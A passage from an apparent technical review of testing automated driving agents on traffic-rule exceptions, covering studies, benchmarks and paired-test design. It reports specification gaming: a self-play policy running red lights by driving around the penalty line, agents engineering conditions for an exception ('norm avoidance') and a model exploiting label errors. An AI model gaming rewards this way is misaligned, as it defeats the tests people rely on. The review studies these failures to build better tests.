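| 2 | Solid | Yes | Crossed without waiting, despite honking | Rose sharply as it crossed |
| 3 | Dashed | No | Crossed | Low |
| 4 | Dashed | Yes | Crossed | Rose gradually |
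| 5 | Solid, then dashed | No | Waited, then crossed once the line was dashed | Low |
| 6 | Solid, then dashed | Yes | Crossed the solid line quickly, despite honking | Rose |
| 7 | Solid, then dashed | Starts partway through | Crossed after a slightly longer wait | Rose |

Conditions 1 and 2 form a changed-answer pair, and the car passes it. Conditions 3 and 4 don't test the exception, because the car is allowed to cross a dashed line anyway.

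The car chooses correctly in conditions 1, 3 and 5, but with little confidence. Constant and colleagues interpret this as vigilance, since a car that was certain conditions were normal couldn't respond to a siren. Another possible reason is that the car only mildly prefers the target in normal conditions, so it has little reason to favour one action over another. Constant and colleagues suggest that a coloured light on the roof could show other drivers how confident the car is. In these simulations, the light would signal low confidence throughout ordinary driving, including during a legal lane change.

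Constant and colleagues set all the preferences by hand to illustrate the method. The car has only two preferences, to reach the target and to avoid hearing honking, and neither concerns the traffic rule. It stays behind the solid line because it expects other drivers to honk if it crosses, so it would have no reason to stay there on a road where nobody would honk. The model also doesn't represent the ambulance's position, so it can't show whether moving over would clear the way.

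They acknowledge that the model suits only one task and doesn't learn from experience. They suggest future versions could learn their settings from local behaviour, and give the example that people in France tend to ignore red pedestrian lights when there is no risk, while people in Germany may wait. A car that learned this way could also pick up illegal habits, so a tester would still need to score it against the law.

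### Learning an exception from rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues used this method to teach a simulated car when to cross a solid line (*Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, 2024). German law generally forbids crossing one but makes an exception when something blocks the lane. Bogdoll's team built 1,000 scenes in the CARLA simulator, each with an 80-metre route and an object somewhere in the lane. The agent receives a small overhead image of the scene and chooses how far to move sideways.

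The reward uses a three-rule version of the rulebook that Censi and colleagues introduced. Avoiding collisions ranks highest, and staying in the lane and staying on the road rank equally below it. A planned path that breaks a rule scores −1 on that rule. All three penalties normally count in full, but near an obstacle the penalties for leaving the lane and the road shrink to a tenth. The agent also earns 60 points for reaching the end of the route in the correct lane, or 10 for reaching it out of position.

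The lane penalty grows with the distance the car travels. If the car needs to drive 20 m in the oncoming lane and the adjustable scaling factor for this rule is 1, the penalty is about 20 points at full weight and 2 points with the exception. Both are far less than the 60 points for finishing, so going round the obstacle would increase the total reward even without an exception. The smaller penalty might make the manoeuvre easier to learn, but the manoeuvre may be worthwhile without it.

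The exception is also broader than the German rule it represents. It relaxes the penalty for leaving the road as much as the penalty for leaving the lane, so an agent could learn to drive on the pavement to get round an obstacle.

The agent trained for 3,000 steps on ordinary streets to learn basic driving, then for about 37,000 steps on streets with blocked lanes. In the scenes that Bogdoll and colleagues plot, the car usually returns to its lane soon after passing the object, which suggests that training with so many obstacles didn't teach it to change lanes out of habit. They don't report a paired test, which would check this directly by running the same street without the object.

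During training, the simulator's exact data (the "ground truth") determines when the exception applies, switching on the smaller penalties as the car approaches an obstacle. After training, the agent chooses a path without the reward, so it has to recognise the obstacle from the image. But every obstacle in its training scenes justified crossing the line. On a real street, a broken-down car and a car waiting at a red light can look much the same, and the agent should cross the line only to pass the broken-down one.

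Bogdoll and colleagues compared two learning algorithms, DreamerV3 and Rainbow, and reported the results as learning curves. Both algorithms failed when they controlled steering and acceleration directly, and adding the exception to the reward made no clear difference. DreamerV3 did much better when it chose a path for a separate controller to follow, and improved further when the reward included the exception, but it never reached a 100% success rate. In most of the failures, the car moved back into its lane too early.

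A learning agent might also deliberately create the conditions for an exception. For example, a car could learn to drive up close behind a queue of traffic so that its lane counts as blocked. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) calls this behaviour "norm avoidance", and its experiments distinguish cases in which the agent itself makes a norm inapplicable from those in which something else does. Florida's necessity defence excludes such cases, because the defendant must not have intentionally caused the emergency. A paired test that starts with the obstacle already in place can't detect this behaviour, so the tester also needs scenes in which the agent could create the conditions for the exception itself.

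### Repairing a trained policy

Retraining an agent whenever a rule changes is slow. Adam and Eiter (2025), in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, instead add a planner that corrects the agent's choices while it runs. They give the example of a car that obeys every traffic rule but overtakes cyclists at an unsettling speed. The "emergency" in the title is the agent's violation of a norm, not an event on the road.

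The planner uses answer set programming, like Tummala and Inclezan's. At each step it receives the current state and the trained agent's ranking of actions. It searches for a sequence of up to *k* actions with the smallest worst-case total penalty, since others may move unpredictably. If several sequences tie, it chooses the one closest to the agent's ranking. The agent takes the first action, and the planner starts again. In the experiments, Adam and Eiter used a version that balances penalties against rewards, so that the agent doesn't get stuck when every plan breaks a rule.

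None of the three test environments involves driving. In Gardener, an agent crosses a grid and should avoid killing plants and frogs. On the largest grid, with 1,000 plants, the original agent killed 11.2 plants on average. An agent that looked one step ahead killed 6.0, and one that looked six steps ahead, with a wider view of the grid, killed 2.7.

The video game Pacman comes closer to testing an exception. Under a "vegan" rule, Pacman may not eat any ghosts. Under a "vegetarian" rule, it may eat only the blue one. Adam and Eiter ran 1,000 games in each setting, and these are the results for the largest maze, with a six-step plan and the wider view:

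| | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Other ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.60 | 1.68 | 81% | 2,581 |
| Vegan rule | 0.01 | 0.02 | 88% | 2,212 |
| Vegetarian rule | 0.54 | 0.02 | 83% | 2,243 |

With the vegetarian rule, Pacman almost completely stopped eating forbidden ghosts but ate nearly as many blue ones as before. A changed-answer pair tests for this selective behaviour. However, the planner had an explicit rule about which ghost was exempt, so it didn't have to infer the exception.

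The third environment is a network router that has to choose which data to store. The planner reduced violations in all five scenarios, but in one, violations involving high-priority data fell only from 95 to 88. The router's memory could not hold all of this data, so some violations were unavoidable.

A driving agent would need to plan further ahead than the Pacman agent. Braking from 50 km/h at 3.5 metres per second squared takes about 4 seconds, so with half-second steps, stopping for a school bus in time would require planning eight steps ahead. In Pacman, planning took no more than 54 milliseconds on average. In Gardener, with frogs on the largest grid, a six-step plan with the wider view took about 6.5 seconds, because the planner had to allow for every way the frogs might move. Planning could also be slow in a driving version, because pedestrians are unpredictable too.

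Adam and Eiter assume that the agent has already broken the norm when the planner takes over. That would be too late for a school bus, so the planner would need to run from the start.

*FixDrive* (2025) applies a similar idea to automated vehicles, using a language model to write the repairs. Each repair is a short rule with a trigger, actions, and sometimes conditions or an ending event. One example sets the planning speed to 30 km/h if the car is in a junction, the light ahead is green and an obstacle is within 20 m. An ending event would be useful for emergency exceptions, because it could make a car return to its lane once an ambulance has passed.

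### Language models that judge legitimacy

A language model can read a description of an emergency its designers never anticipated. In *PAVE*, Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models can judge when breaking a rule is justified. Their agents are pedestrians in a small simulated town, not drivers, but they face traffic rules such as stopping at red lights.

The language model first lists what is happening around the pedestrian, including the distance and severity of any threat. It then gives five scores from 1 to 100: the risk of punishment, how many people nearby obey the rule, how strongly others expect obedience, the benefit of breaking the rule, and the legitimacy of breaking it. The legitimacy score depends on three criteria:

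- **Necessity:** obeying the rule would cause real harm.
- **Proportionality:** the violation is the minimum action needed.
- **Absence of alternatives:** no lawful action would achieve the same outcome.

If legitimacy is below the pedestrian's threshold, the prompt instructs the model to obey the rule, however large the benefit of breaking it. The model sets each threshold from a description of the pedestrian's personality. For example, it gives a threshold of 75 to a retired teacher who respects rules and 40 to a fashion designer who trusts her own judgement.

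These criteria resemble Florida's necessity defence but omit its requirement that the harm avoided outweigh the harm caused. The omission matters less for pedestrians, who mainly endanger themselves by crossing on red. But if a car's passenger will die without immediate treatment, and the only way to reach the hospital in time is to pass a stopped school bus, doing so could meet all three criteria even though it endangers a child.

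Yehia and colleagues tested three scenarios, with five runs of each:

1. A fire breaks out in a café with eight pedestrians inside, and their escape route crosses a junction with a red light.
2. The same fire breaks out, but traffic officers stand at two of the junctions.
3. Two commuters are 15 minutes late for a meeting and see other people jaywalk.

The pedestrians broke no rules before the fire. During the fire, pedestrians controlled by GPT-4o broke a relevant rule at 81% of decision points and those controlled by GPT-4o-mini at 62%, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B in between. All four models date from 2024, so the figures may not apply to newer ones.

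The researchers also removed the instruction to comply when legitimacy is low, and compared both versions with an earlier design for simulated people that has none of PAVE's modules. The results for GPT-4o were as follows:

| | Full PAVE | Without the legitimacy instruction | Earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a relevant rule during the fire | 81% | 86% | 12% |
| Broke an unrelated rule during the fire | 2% | 21% | 31% |
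| Obeyed an officer during the fire | 94% | 78% | 16% |
| Jaywalked when late | 4% | 39% | 58% |

The legitimacy instruction had little effect on whether the pedestrians escaped the fire, but a large effect on whether they broke rules without good reason. A test that used only the fire scenario and counted only relevant violations would show almost no benefit from the instruction.

The fire scenario works as a changed-answer pair, because the same pedestrians walk the same streets with and without a fire. The lateness scenario lacks this comparison. Both commuters are late in every run, so we can't tell how much of the jaywalking came from urgency and how much from copying other people. It also involved only two commuters and five runs, so the percentages are based on few independent cases.

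### How much the prompt decides

The PAVE prompt contains examples that closely match the test scenarios. In these examples, a severe fire two tiles away gives a legitimacy score of 92 for running a red light, while time pressure gives a score of 12 and doesn't satisfy necessity. In the experiment, one pedestrian's model scored a fire of the same severity and distance at 91, and being late at 12 to 14. The results therefore show that the model can apply a policy it has been given, but not that it would reach the same policy by itself. Testing that would require emergencies unlike the ones in the prompt.

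The wording of instructions can greatly affect how often agents break a rule. Removing the legitimacy instruction increased jaywalking from 4% to 39%, even though the model, the streets and the commuters' personalities stayed the same.

The earlier design has the opposite problem. In it, the model rates how important events are, and the prompt's examples of important events include a break-up and a college acceptance. GPT-4o rated the fire's importance at 29 out of 100 on average, and some pedestrians waited at the red light while the café burned. In PAVE, the same model rated the fire's severity at 86.5 on average. A model can therefore appear unable to recognise an emergency because its designer had it rate importance instead of severity.

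Yehia and colleagues report that their pedestrians broke fewer rules near an officer, which they say matches findings about human behaviour that they had not set out to reproduce. However, the prompt instructs the model to give a risk score of 70 to 95 within three tiles of an officer and 10 to 25 beyond ten tiles, so at least part of the pattern comes from the instructions.

Thirty evaluators rated excerpts from the simulations for plausibility on a seven-point scale, and gave PAVE an average of 5.78 and the earlier design 3.42. The study didn't compare the pedestrians' decisions with those of real people. People might find a decision plausible even if it is illegal or dangerous, so these ratings can't replace an oracle based on traffic law.

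In a taxi, urgency may come from the passenger. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) trains a driving agent to follow the commands "fast", "comfort" and "stop". If the car seems to ignore a request, a language model gives the passenger a reason, such as a red light or a pedestrian crossing. A test could give the agent the same pedestrian crossing under "comfort" and "fast" and check that it stops both times. The explanation shouldn't count towards the score, because the language model writes it from a summary of the surroundings and it may not be the reason the driving agent stopped.

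An agent that remembers a justified exception can also apply it in ordinary conditions. *MemEvoBench* (2026), which tests language-model agents in conversation, includes cases in which an agent remembers justified uses of the emergency lane and then recommends the lane to someone who is only stuck in slow traffic. PAVE guards against this by scoring legitimacy only from current conditions. A tester should clear the agent's memory between the two runs of a pair. To see whether the exception persists, the tester could also run the emergency first and keep the memory for the ordinary run.

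### Recognition, weighing and execution

An agent can fail to notice an emergency, notice it but give it the wrong weight, or decide correctly and then carry out the manoeuvre badly. The experiments leave different parts of this to the agent:

| Experiment | Recognition | Weighing | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and colleagues | The car can be misled by a siren, but always sees the line correctly | Follows from preferences set by hand | Every move succeeds |
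| Bogdoll and colleagues | The agent can miss an obstacle in the image | Learned from rewards set by hand | The car can return to its lane too early |
| Adam and Eiter | The planner receives the exact state | Follows from penalties set by hand, but the planner may not look far enough ahead | Others can move unpredictably |
| Yehia and colleagues | The model can misjudge a threat's severity | The model can misjudge legitimacy, despite the examples in the prompt | The pedestrian can break unrelated rules |

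*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) tests a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a 3 × 3 grid. The law in this test bars the cube from the centre cell unless a sign turns green. The robot has to estimate the cube's position from camera images. When the planner rejected every move that it predicted would be illegal, the arm obeyed the law in 64.7% of 400 runs, compared with about 11% when the planner ignored the law.

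Adding a safety margin for errors in the estimated position raised the figure to 88.7%. The margin eliminated about two-thirds of the violations without changing the law, which suggests that many of them came from small errors in the cube's estimated or predicted position. Waldner and colleagues also ran a version that reads the cube's true position from the simulator, which rules out perception errors, as Wan and colleagues' idealised components do.

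If a car with exact data still fails to make way for an ambulance, its planned path can help show why. A car that never planned to cross the line gave the emergency too little weight, while one that planned to cross but stopped halfway failed to carry out its plan.

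## Rule-compliance suites in driving simulators

In a driving simulator, unlike a grid world, the agent has to choose a speed and a path many times a second. Several recent suites use simulators to measure rule compliance over thousands of scenes, but they mostly vary the sign, the road or the weather, not whether there is an emergency. A high score therefore shows that an agent obeys a rule in ordinary traffic, but not what it would do with a sick passenger aboard or an ambulance behind it.

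### Routes that reward a violation

*TrafficSignBench* covers 34 traffic signs in 29 types of scenario. Each type uses 100 pieces of the Moscow street map, and each piece has 10 variants that differ in details such as traffic density and starting speed. That makes 29,000 scenarios, of which 5,800 are for testing and the rest for training.

The designers built the scenes around the violation, because random placement would have given few cars any reason to break a rule. For signs that restrict routes, two roads lead to the destination, and the shorter one is prohibited. For priority signs, a convoy waits on the main road and sets off just as the ego vehicle approaches. At crossings, some pedestrians arrive late or follow one another in groups, so it isn't safe to drive on after the first person has crossed.

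The main score is the percentage of runs in which the car both obeys the sign and reaches its destination. The designers tested 17 planners: eight standard ones, the same eight with the rules enforced from outside, and one that they trained further on examples of lawful driving. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Planner | Arrived, lawfully or not | Priority signs | Speed signs | Obstacle signs | Routing signs | All 29 types |
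|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM, a simple car-following model | 66.4 | 14.6 | 26.6 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 7.2 |
| CaRL, trained by reinforcement learning | 73.7 | 2.0 | 10.2 | 3.7 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| PlanT-2, trained to imitate expert driving | 56.1 | 5.8 | 29.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 5.9 |
| PlanT-2 after further training | 74.8 | 57.2 | 96.2 | 90.8 | 58.4 | 72.3 |
| CaRL with the rules enforced | 81.3 | 80.6 | 95.2 | 87.9 | 68.5 | 80.0 |

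The standard planners have no explicit access to the rules, which largely explains their scores. A planner that can't detect that the shorter road is closed will take it. The results show that ordinary training doesn't teach a planner to interpret signs, but they don't show that a planner would disobey a sign it could interpret.

The table also shows that arrival rate is a poor guide to compliance. CaRL and the retrained PlanT-2 arrive about equally often, but CaRL does so lawfully in 2.9% of runs and PlanT-2 in 72.3%. Collision rate is a better guide overall, and its rank correlation with the main score is −0.93 across nine planners. For routing signs the correlation is only 0.07, presumably because a car can drive the wrong way down an empty street without hitting anything.

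The retrained planner violated the sign in 198 of the 5,800 test runs (3.4%), and in another 24.7% it obeyed the sign but never reached its destination. With one sign that prescribes a direction of travel, it complied in all 200 runs but completed only 36% of them, because it often crashed or left the road. Those 200 runs used only 20 maps, with ten variants of each, so they are weaker evidence of compliance than 200 independent runs would be. The upper limit on the violation rate would be 1.5% if the variants were fully independent and 14% if they added no information.

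None of the scenarios contains an emergency or requires the car to break a rule. Even in the obstacle scenes, a detour sign directs the car around the obstacle. The always-obedient car from the first section would therefore get a perfect score if it drove well enough to arrive. The data used to retrain the planner also contains no justified exceptions, because the designers kept an example only if the car arrived without violating the sign.

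The two-road maps would still work well for same-answer pairs. The shorter road to a hospital would be closed in both runs, and only the passenger's condition would change. The planner would need an input for urgency, which the 17 planners don't appear to have. For a changed-answer pair, the tester could remove the detour sign, leave the obstacle, and paint a solid line beside it.

### Removing a single cue

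In one matched comparison, *TrafficSignBench* replayed 580 test scenes with the retrained planner, keeping the signs as objects but removing the information about which sign was which. Compliance fell from 90.3% to 28.9%.

This comparison helps show how much of the planner's compliance came from the signs. For routing signs, the planner complied in 50.9% of runs when it couldn't identify the sign, so another planner that scored 50% on those signs might be ignoring them completely. At pedestrian crossings, the planner complied in every run with or without the sign, because it could still see the road markings and the people.

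The exact percentages need some caution because the same planner had quite different results on the full test set, with compliance of 96.6% overall and about 81% at crossings, rather than 90.3% and 100%. The comparison used one variant of each map, not a random sample, but the differences are still large. Some of the drop may also have occurred because the anonymous sign was not in the planner's training. Replacing a "no entry" sign with a familiar sign that permits entry would avoid this problem. Neither the differences between test sets nor the unfamiliar sign is likely to account for a fall of 61 percentage points.

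A similar experiment on a different agent had the opposite result. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained a policy by self-play, in which many copies of the policy share the road and learn by trial and error without human examples. They used a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they eventually want to deploy it. The reward penalised collisions and running red lights but did not cover the lines where cars on a side road must give way.

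The researchers built 63 scenes in which two cars would collide if neither slowed down, to test whether the policy had learned to give way anyway. There were no collisions. The car on the side road gave way in 41% of scenes and the car on the main road in 59%. The researchers then hid the lines from the policy and reran the scenes. This changed only one scene, in which the car on the side road now gave way.

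The matched runs make it very unlikely that the policy had half learned the rule, as the 41% figure alone might suggest. A policy that used the lines at all should have behaved differently without them in more than one of the 63 scenes. The cars were evidently using something else, such as their speeds and positions, to decide who went first. The main advantage of matched runs over a pass rate, which measures only how often the agent did the right thing, is that they show whether the rule influenced its behavior.

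Sisask and colleagues made another matched change at pedestrian crossings, where the conclusion depends on the oracle. In 64 scenes with a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, the car stopped in 39%. When the pedestrian in the same scenes walked across, the car stopped in 14%, drove across in front of the pedestrian in 15%, and passed behind them in 71%. The researchers count passing behind as yielding, so the yielding rate rises from 39% to 85%. Under an oracle that requires the car to stop, the rate would fall from 39% to 14%.

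Washington's law, described earlier, falls between the two, because a car may legally pass behind a pedestrian only if the pedestrian is far enough away. The simulated pedestrians also followed fixed paths. Real pedestrians might have stepped back when the car kept coming, and the car would then have gone first in some of the 71%.

The policy learned an imperfect version of the red-light rule. The simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane that enters the junction, and penalises a car for touching it. The policy sometimes avoided the penalty by driving through the oncoming lane, around the end of the line, and running the light. When the researchers tested the policy in CARLA and reviewed 110 red-light violations, they attributed 16% to this manoeuvre. Most of the rest occurred because CARLA applies a stricter test than the original simulator. It also fails a car that has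 crossed the line legally but isn't fully inside the junction when the light turns red.

These results describe one small policy, not self-play in general. On one set of CARLA routes, its driving score was 29 out of 100, while Gigaflow, the larger self-play system it was modelled on, scored 93.

The sign experiment and the self-play experiments remove the rule's cue or start the pedestrian walking. They don't add an emergency, so they don't test normal against emergency conditions, but they work well as a first step. If a car behaves the same when the school bus's flashing lights are hidden, it isn't following the school-bus rule, and there is little point in testing whether it would stop following the rule in an emergency.

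### Bad weather is not an emergency

Ice and fog make driving more dangerous, but they are different from emergencies. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*. Their driving agent is a vision-language-action model, which takes in a camera image and text and produces steering and throttle commands. They first trained it to imitate an automated expert in CARLA, then trained it further with a reward for following three parts of Britain's Highway Code.

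Each part became a numerical check. For speed, the program calculates separate safe limits for the road layout, nearby road users, weather and visibility, then applies the lowest. For following distance, it multiplies a basic stopping distance by the largest factor that applies. For example, with a basic distance of 40 m, a factor of 2 for a wet road and a factor of 1.5 for poor visibility, the car would have to stay 80 m back. The third check is whether the car starts to slow when a pedestrian or cyclist has priority.

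| Check | After imitation only | After further training, best version |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on clear, wet or bending roads | 100% | 100% |
| Speed in poor visibility | 98.4% | 100% |
| Speed on icy roads | 43.6% | 100% |
| Following distance | 75% to 87%, depending on conditions | 2 to 4 points higher |
| Slowing for people with priority | 0% | 100% |

The overall pass rate after imitation was 92.9%, even though the model never slowed for people with priority. Such scenes were too small a part of the total to affect the average much. The result on icy roads occurred because the model copied the expert, which didn't always slow down for ice.

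Comparing a dry road with an icy one tests whether the car adapts its driving to the conditions. Ice lowers the speed that the rule allows, but the rule still applies, whereas an emergency raises the question of whether the rule should apply at all. Varying both at once could also ruin a paired test. If a tester ran the ordinary trip on a dry road and the urgent trip on an icy one, this model's speed compliance after imitation training would fall from 100% to 43.6% even if the urgency had no effect.

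Testing ordinary and urgent trips on both dry and icy roads would separate the effect of urgency from the effect of ice. It would also show whether the two compound each other, for example if the car speeds for a sick passenger only when ice has already made its choice of speed unreliable.

The perfect scores after further training deserve some scepticism. Dagda and colleagues tested the model on about 3,600 stored images. It predicted its next five actions for each image, and a simple motion model calculated where they would take the car. Those actions did not affect the images the model saw next, as they would in closed-loop simulation. The priority check also required the car only to begin slowing, not to stop in time.

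The "icy" label may also be wrong for some roads that were only wet. The researchers describe the weather in their data as clear and rainy, and a separate vision-language model labelled the road surface from the images. Because the same labels determined both the reward and the test result, the driving model could score 100% by responding to the labelling model's mistakes.

It is also unclear how much the model learned about pedestrians in particular. When the researchers left the priority rule out of the reward, violations of that rule rose from 0% to 6.1%. But they also rose to 5.4% when the speed rule was left out instead, and to 4.4% without the following-distance rule. All three rules reward slowing down, and the best version of the model braked more often than the other two versions when driving straight (38.7% of cases, compared with about 30%). A general tendency to brake could explain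 part of the improvement. Removing the pedestrian from each image and checking whether the car still slows would test this directly.

### Exam questions about conflicting rules

*DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines conflicts between rules, which is closer to the subject of changed-answer pairs. It contains about 70,000 multiple-choice questions built from the traffic codes of five countries. Most of the work tests language models, which are given four frames from a CARLA scene and must choose what the driver should do.

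They first split each code into single rules and labelled each with the action it concerns and whether it permits, requires or forbids that action. A program then paired rules about the same action. Two rules conflict if one requires the action and the other forbids it, or if no speed satisfies both, as when an expressway has a minimum of 110 km/h but fog imposes a maximum of 30 km/h. A language model discarded pairs of rules that couldn't apply in the same place at the same time.

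The questions have five levels. The first involves a single rule, the next three involve compatible rules, and the fifth involves rules in conflict. These are some of the scores, in per cent, where guessing would give 25:

| Model | One rule | Two fixed rules, such as signs | Two rules about other road users | One of each | Conflicting rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 pro | 86.9 | 83.7 | 72.1 | 69.8 | 44.2 |
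| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.8 | 82.2 | 71.0 | 69.6 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 72.5 | 66.6 | 63.8 | 55.4 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B with further training and other aids | 90.3 | 89.8 | 83.7 | 78.7 | 60.2 |

Giving the models a written description of the scene instead of images raised the best score on conflicts only to 47.4%, so image recognition is not the main problem. GPT-5 pro's score fell to 34.8% when the scene had five rules instead of two. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Thirty human drivers answered a sample of 100 questions from each level and got more than 98% right.

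The answers to the conflict questions follow a fixed priority order, from highest to lowest: pedestrian safety, making way for emergency vehicles, instructions from people directing traffic, traffic lights, signs, road markings, right of way between vehicles, defensive driving, and emergency exceptions. Ma and colleagues cite two Chinese laws as the basis for this order, but the questions also cover the United States, Britain, Japan and Australia. If an ambulance is behind a car at a red light, for example, the car should move forward under this order, but under Britain's Highway Code it should comply with the light. A model that answers according to British law could therefore lose a mark.

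Ranking "emergency exceptions" last is also questionable. It makes sense if the term covers only urgent trips, because the car then never runs a red light for a sick passenger. But if the term also covers immediate hazards, the car has to wait behind a fallen tree rather than cross a solid line to get around it.

Some of the difficulty may come from how the questions were written. The language model that wrote them was instructed to include borderline situations and counterintuitive correct answers. Its instructions also contained a worked example in which an ambulance approaches from behind. In the explanation, the correct answer is A, pulling over at once, but the answer field lists B, continuing at the same speed. Three language models, including the one that wrote the questions, checked every question, and experts reviewed a 5% sample, so the mistake may have done no harm.

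A conflict question is half of a changed-answer pair. The other half would be the same scene without the higher-ranking rule's trigger, such as the same red light without the ambulance. The single-rule questions can't serve as that half because they use different scenes. GPT-5 pro scored 86.9% on single-rule questions and 44.2% on conflict questions. If the scenes matched, it would have answered both halves correctly in at least 31.1% of pairs (86.9 + 44.2 − 100) and at most 44.2%.

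Choosing the right answer is also different from driving correctly. Models trained on the questions predicted paths closer to those of human drivers, with an average error of 2.68 m instead of 3.24 m in one case. However, a path close to a human driver's can still cross a stop line.

### Ambulances in CARLA's benchmarks

CARLA's public Leaderboard for driving agents includes a scenario in which an emergency vehicle approaches the ego vehicle from behind. An agent that doesn't let it pass receives a penalty. Bench2Drive, a benchmark built on CARLA, also includes this kind of scenario.

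Such a scenario is only the emergency run of a changed-answer pair, and a car that habitually drifts to the side when anything approaches from behind would pass it. In the ordinary run, the matching van described earlier would replace the ambulance, and the car would have to keep its lane. The tester would also have to make sure that the car can't let the ambulance through without breaking a rule. If the lane on the right is empty, the car can move over legally, and the scenario tests only whether it notices the ambulance.

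Overall driving scores don't isolate yielding because they combine it with route completion, collisions and other infractions. Ma and colleagues converted some of their scenes into 15 short closed-loop routes and tested two driving systems, UniAD and VAD, on them. UniAD's driving score was 27.6, compared with 45.8 on Bench2Drive, and VAD's was 26.7, compared with 42.4. Each system succeeded on two of the 15 routes (13.3%). The lower scores suggest that the new routes are harder, but they don't show whether the systems failed because of conflicting rules, heavier traffic or unfamiliar roads.

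To run a school-bus pair, a simulator needs a bus with flashing signals that the agent can perceive, children who can get off the bus, and a way for the oracle to read whether the signals are on. The specification language in *LawBreaker*, for example, can identify a vehicle as a bus or as a priority vehicle such as an ambulance, but the variables that Sun and colleagues list don't include a bus's signals. Without such a variable, the oracle can't apply the formula from the section on scoring.

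### Searching for violations

The suites above use scenes that their designers planned in advance. *LawBreaker* showed in 2022 that it can be productive to search instead for scenes in which the car breaks the law. Sun and colleagues examined 60 articles of China's traffic regulations and could write 57 of them as formulas. They could test only 24, mostly because the simulator's maps lacked features such as railway crossings. The untested formulas included those for all 12 motorway articles, because the maps had no suitable road.

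The search begins by listing the different ways to break a law. Suppose a rule says that the car must stop if the light is red or an officer signals. With a for the red light, b for the officer and c for stopping, the rule is

G((a or b) → c),

and there are two ways to break it:

F(a and not c) and F(b and not c).

The program searches for an example of each. Otherwise, it might find many ways to run a red light and never test the officer's signal.

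The search starts by running random scenes and measuring how close each came to each kind of violation. It then combines and alters the scenes that came closest, changing details such as the positions and speeds of other vehicles, the weather and the time of day, and runs the new scenes. Once it has found one kind of violation, it concentrates on the kinds it has not yet found.

Sun and colleagues applied this to Baidu's driving software, Apollo. Apollo broke 14 of the 24 laws, and 173 of the generated scenes ended in an accident. In one scene, the car had already reached the stop line when the light turned yellow, but hesitated so long that it crossed on red. In another, it had room to stop but drove through on yellow and caused a crash. The first failure calls for a more decisive car and the second for a more cautious one, but a count of yellow-light violations would not distinguish them.

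The search isn't a paired test, because it alters many features of a scene at once. But a tester could adapt it to look for pairs. Let ρₙ be the robustness of the ordinary run and ρₑ that of the emergency run, with positive numbers for compliance. To find same-answer pairs that the car fails only in the emergency, the program would look for scenes with a large value of

min(ρₙ, −ρₑ).

If the car stops 3 m short of the line in the ordinary run and 6 m past it in the emergency run, the value is min(3, 6) = 3. If it overshoots in both runs, by 2 m and 6 m, the value is min(−2, 6) = −2, so the search would rank the first scene higher. Each scene would take two simulations instead of one.

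Later tools automate other parts of the process. TARGET, which *DriveCombo* builds on, turns the text of a single traffic rule into a simulated scene. Ma and colleagues extended it to several rules and several other road users at once. FixDrive, discussed in the previous section, generates repairs for the behaviour that causes violations.

### Tracing a violation to one message

Finding a violation doesn't show what caused it. Wan and colleagues illustrate this with the first fatal collision between an automated vehicle and a pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car detected her 5.2 seconds before the impact but classified her as a stationary vehicle, and later as an unknown stationary object. Each change of label erased the record of her movement, so the software couldn't predict that she was about to enter the car's path. Someone who saw only the prediction would blame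 the prediction component, but the fault began in perception.

Their method of replacing one component at a time with an ideal version, described earlier, can distinguish between these explanations. It can also identify the message that caused the failure. This saves considerable effort, because the components of a driving system exchange more than 100 messages a second, and a single planning message can contain over a thousand numbers. In tests that included deliberately inserted faults, the method found the right message in more than 98% of cases, within 20 minutes.

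Several of the simulator studies give the planner information that it would normally get from perception. *TrafficSignBench* gives its planners the identity of each sign, the self-play policy receives the exact positions of other road users, and Sun and colleagues gave Apollo the true state of the scene. Violations in these studies therefore can't come from failing to see a sign or a pedestrian, but a planner that passes could still fail on the road if its cameras miss an ambulance.

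If a car with perfect perception and prediction still blocks an ambulance, the method identifies the planner as the source of the failure. It doesn't show whether the planner lacks a rule about ambulances or has one but ranks it below the rule against crossing a solid line. The tester could check by repeating the emergency run with a dashed line. If the car now moves over, it has a rule about ambulances but gives the solid line priority. If it still doesn't move, it probably has no such rule.

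## Tests with physical cars and the step from simulator to track

A car that passes a test in a simulator may fail the same test on a track. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call this false confidence. This error can put a dangerous car on the road. The opposite error, a false alarm, wastes engineers' time because the car fails in simulation but passes on the track.

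One review covers 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving tests. Many compare sensor data (107 studies) or the car's behaviour, such as its speed and path (96). Another 26 report collision rates, but only eight report pass/fail rates or how often a driver had to take over. This leaves little direct evidence on how often a physical car repeats a simulated pass or failure, since two runs with similar images and paths can still get different verdicts.

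### A hesitating pedestrian on a closed track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) ran the same scenes in a simulator and at a test site in Concord, California. A Lincoln running Baidu's Apollo software turned right at a junction while a pedestrian started across its path, hesitated partway and walked on. On the track, a dummy on a motor-driven platform played the pedestrian. The simulator used a detailed copy of the site's streets.

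Three numbers defined each case: how long the pedestrian waited before setting off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. The researchers ran 1,294 combinations in the simulator. The test oracle recorded a failure if the car's centre came within 2.5 m of the pedestrian's centre, which happened in about 2% of cases. The researchers then chose seven cases for the track and did 23 runs in total.

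| Result in simulation | Cases | Safe runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
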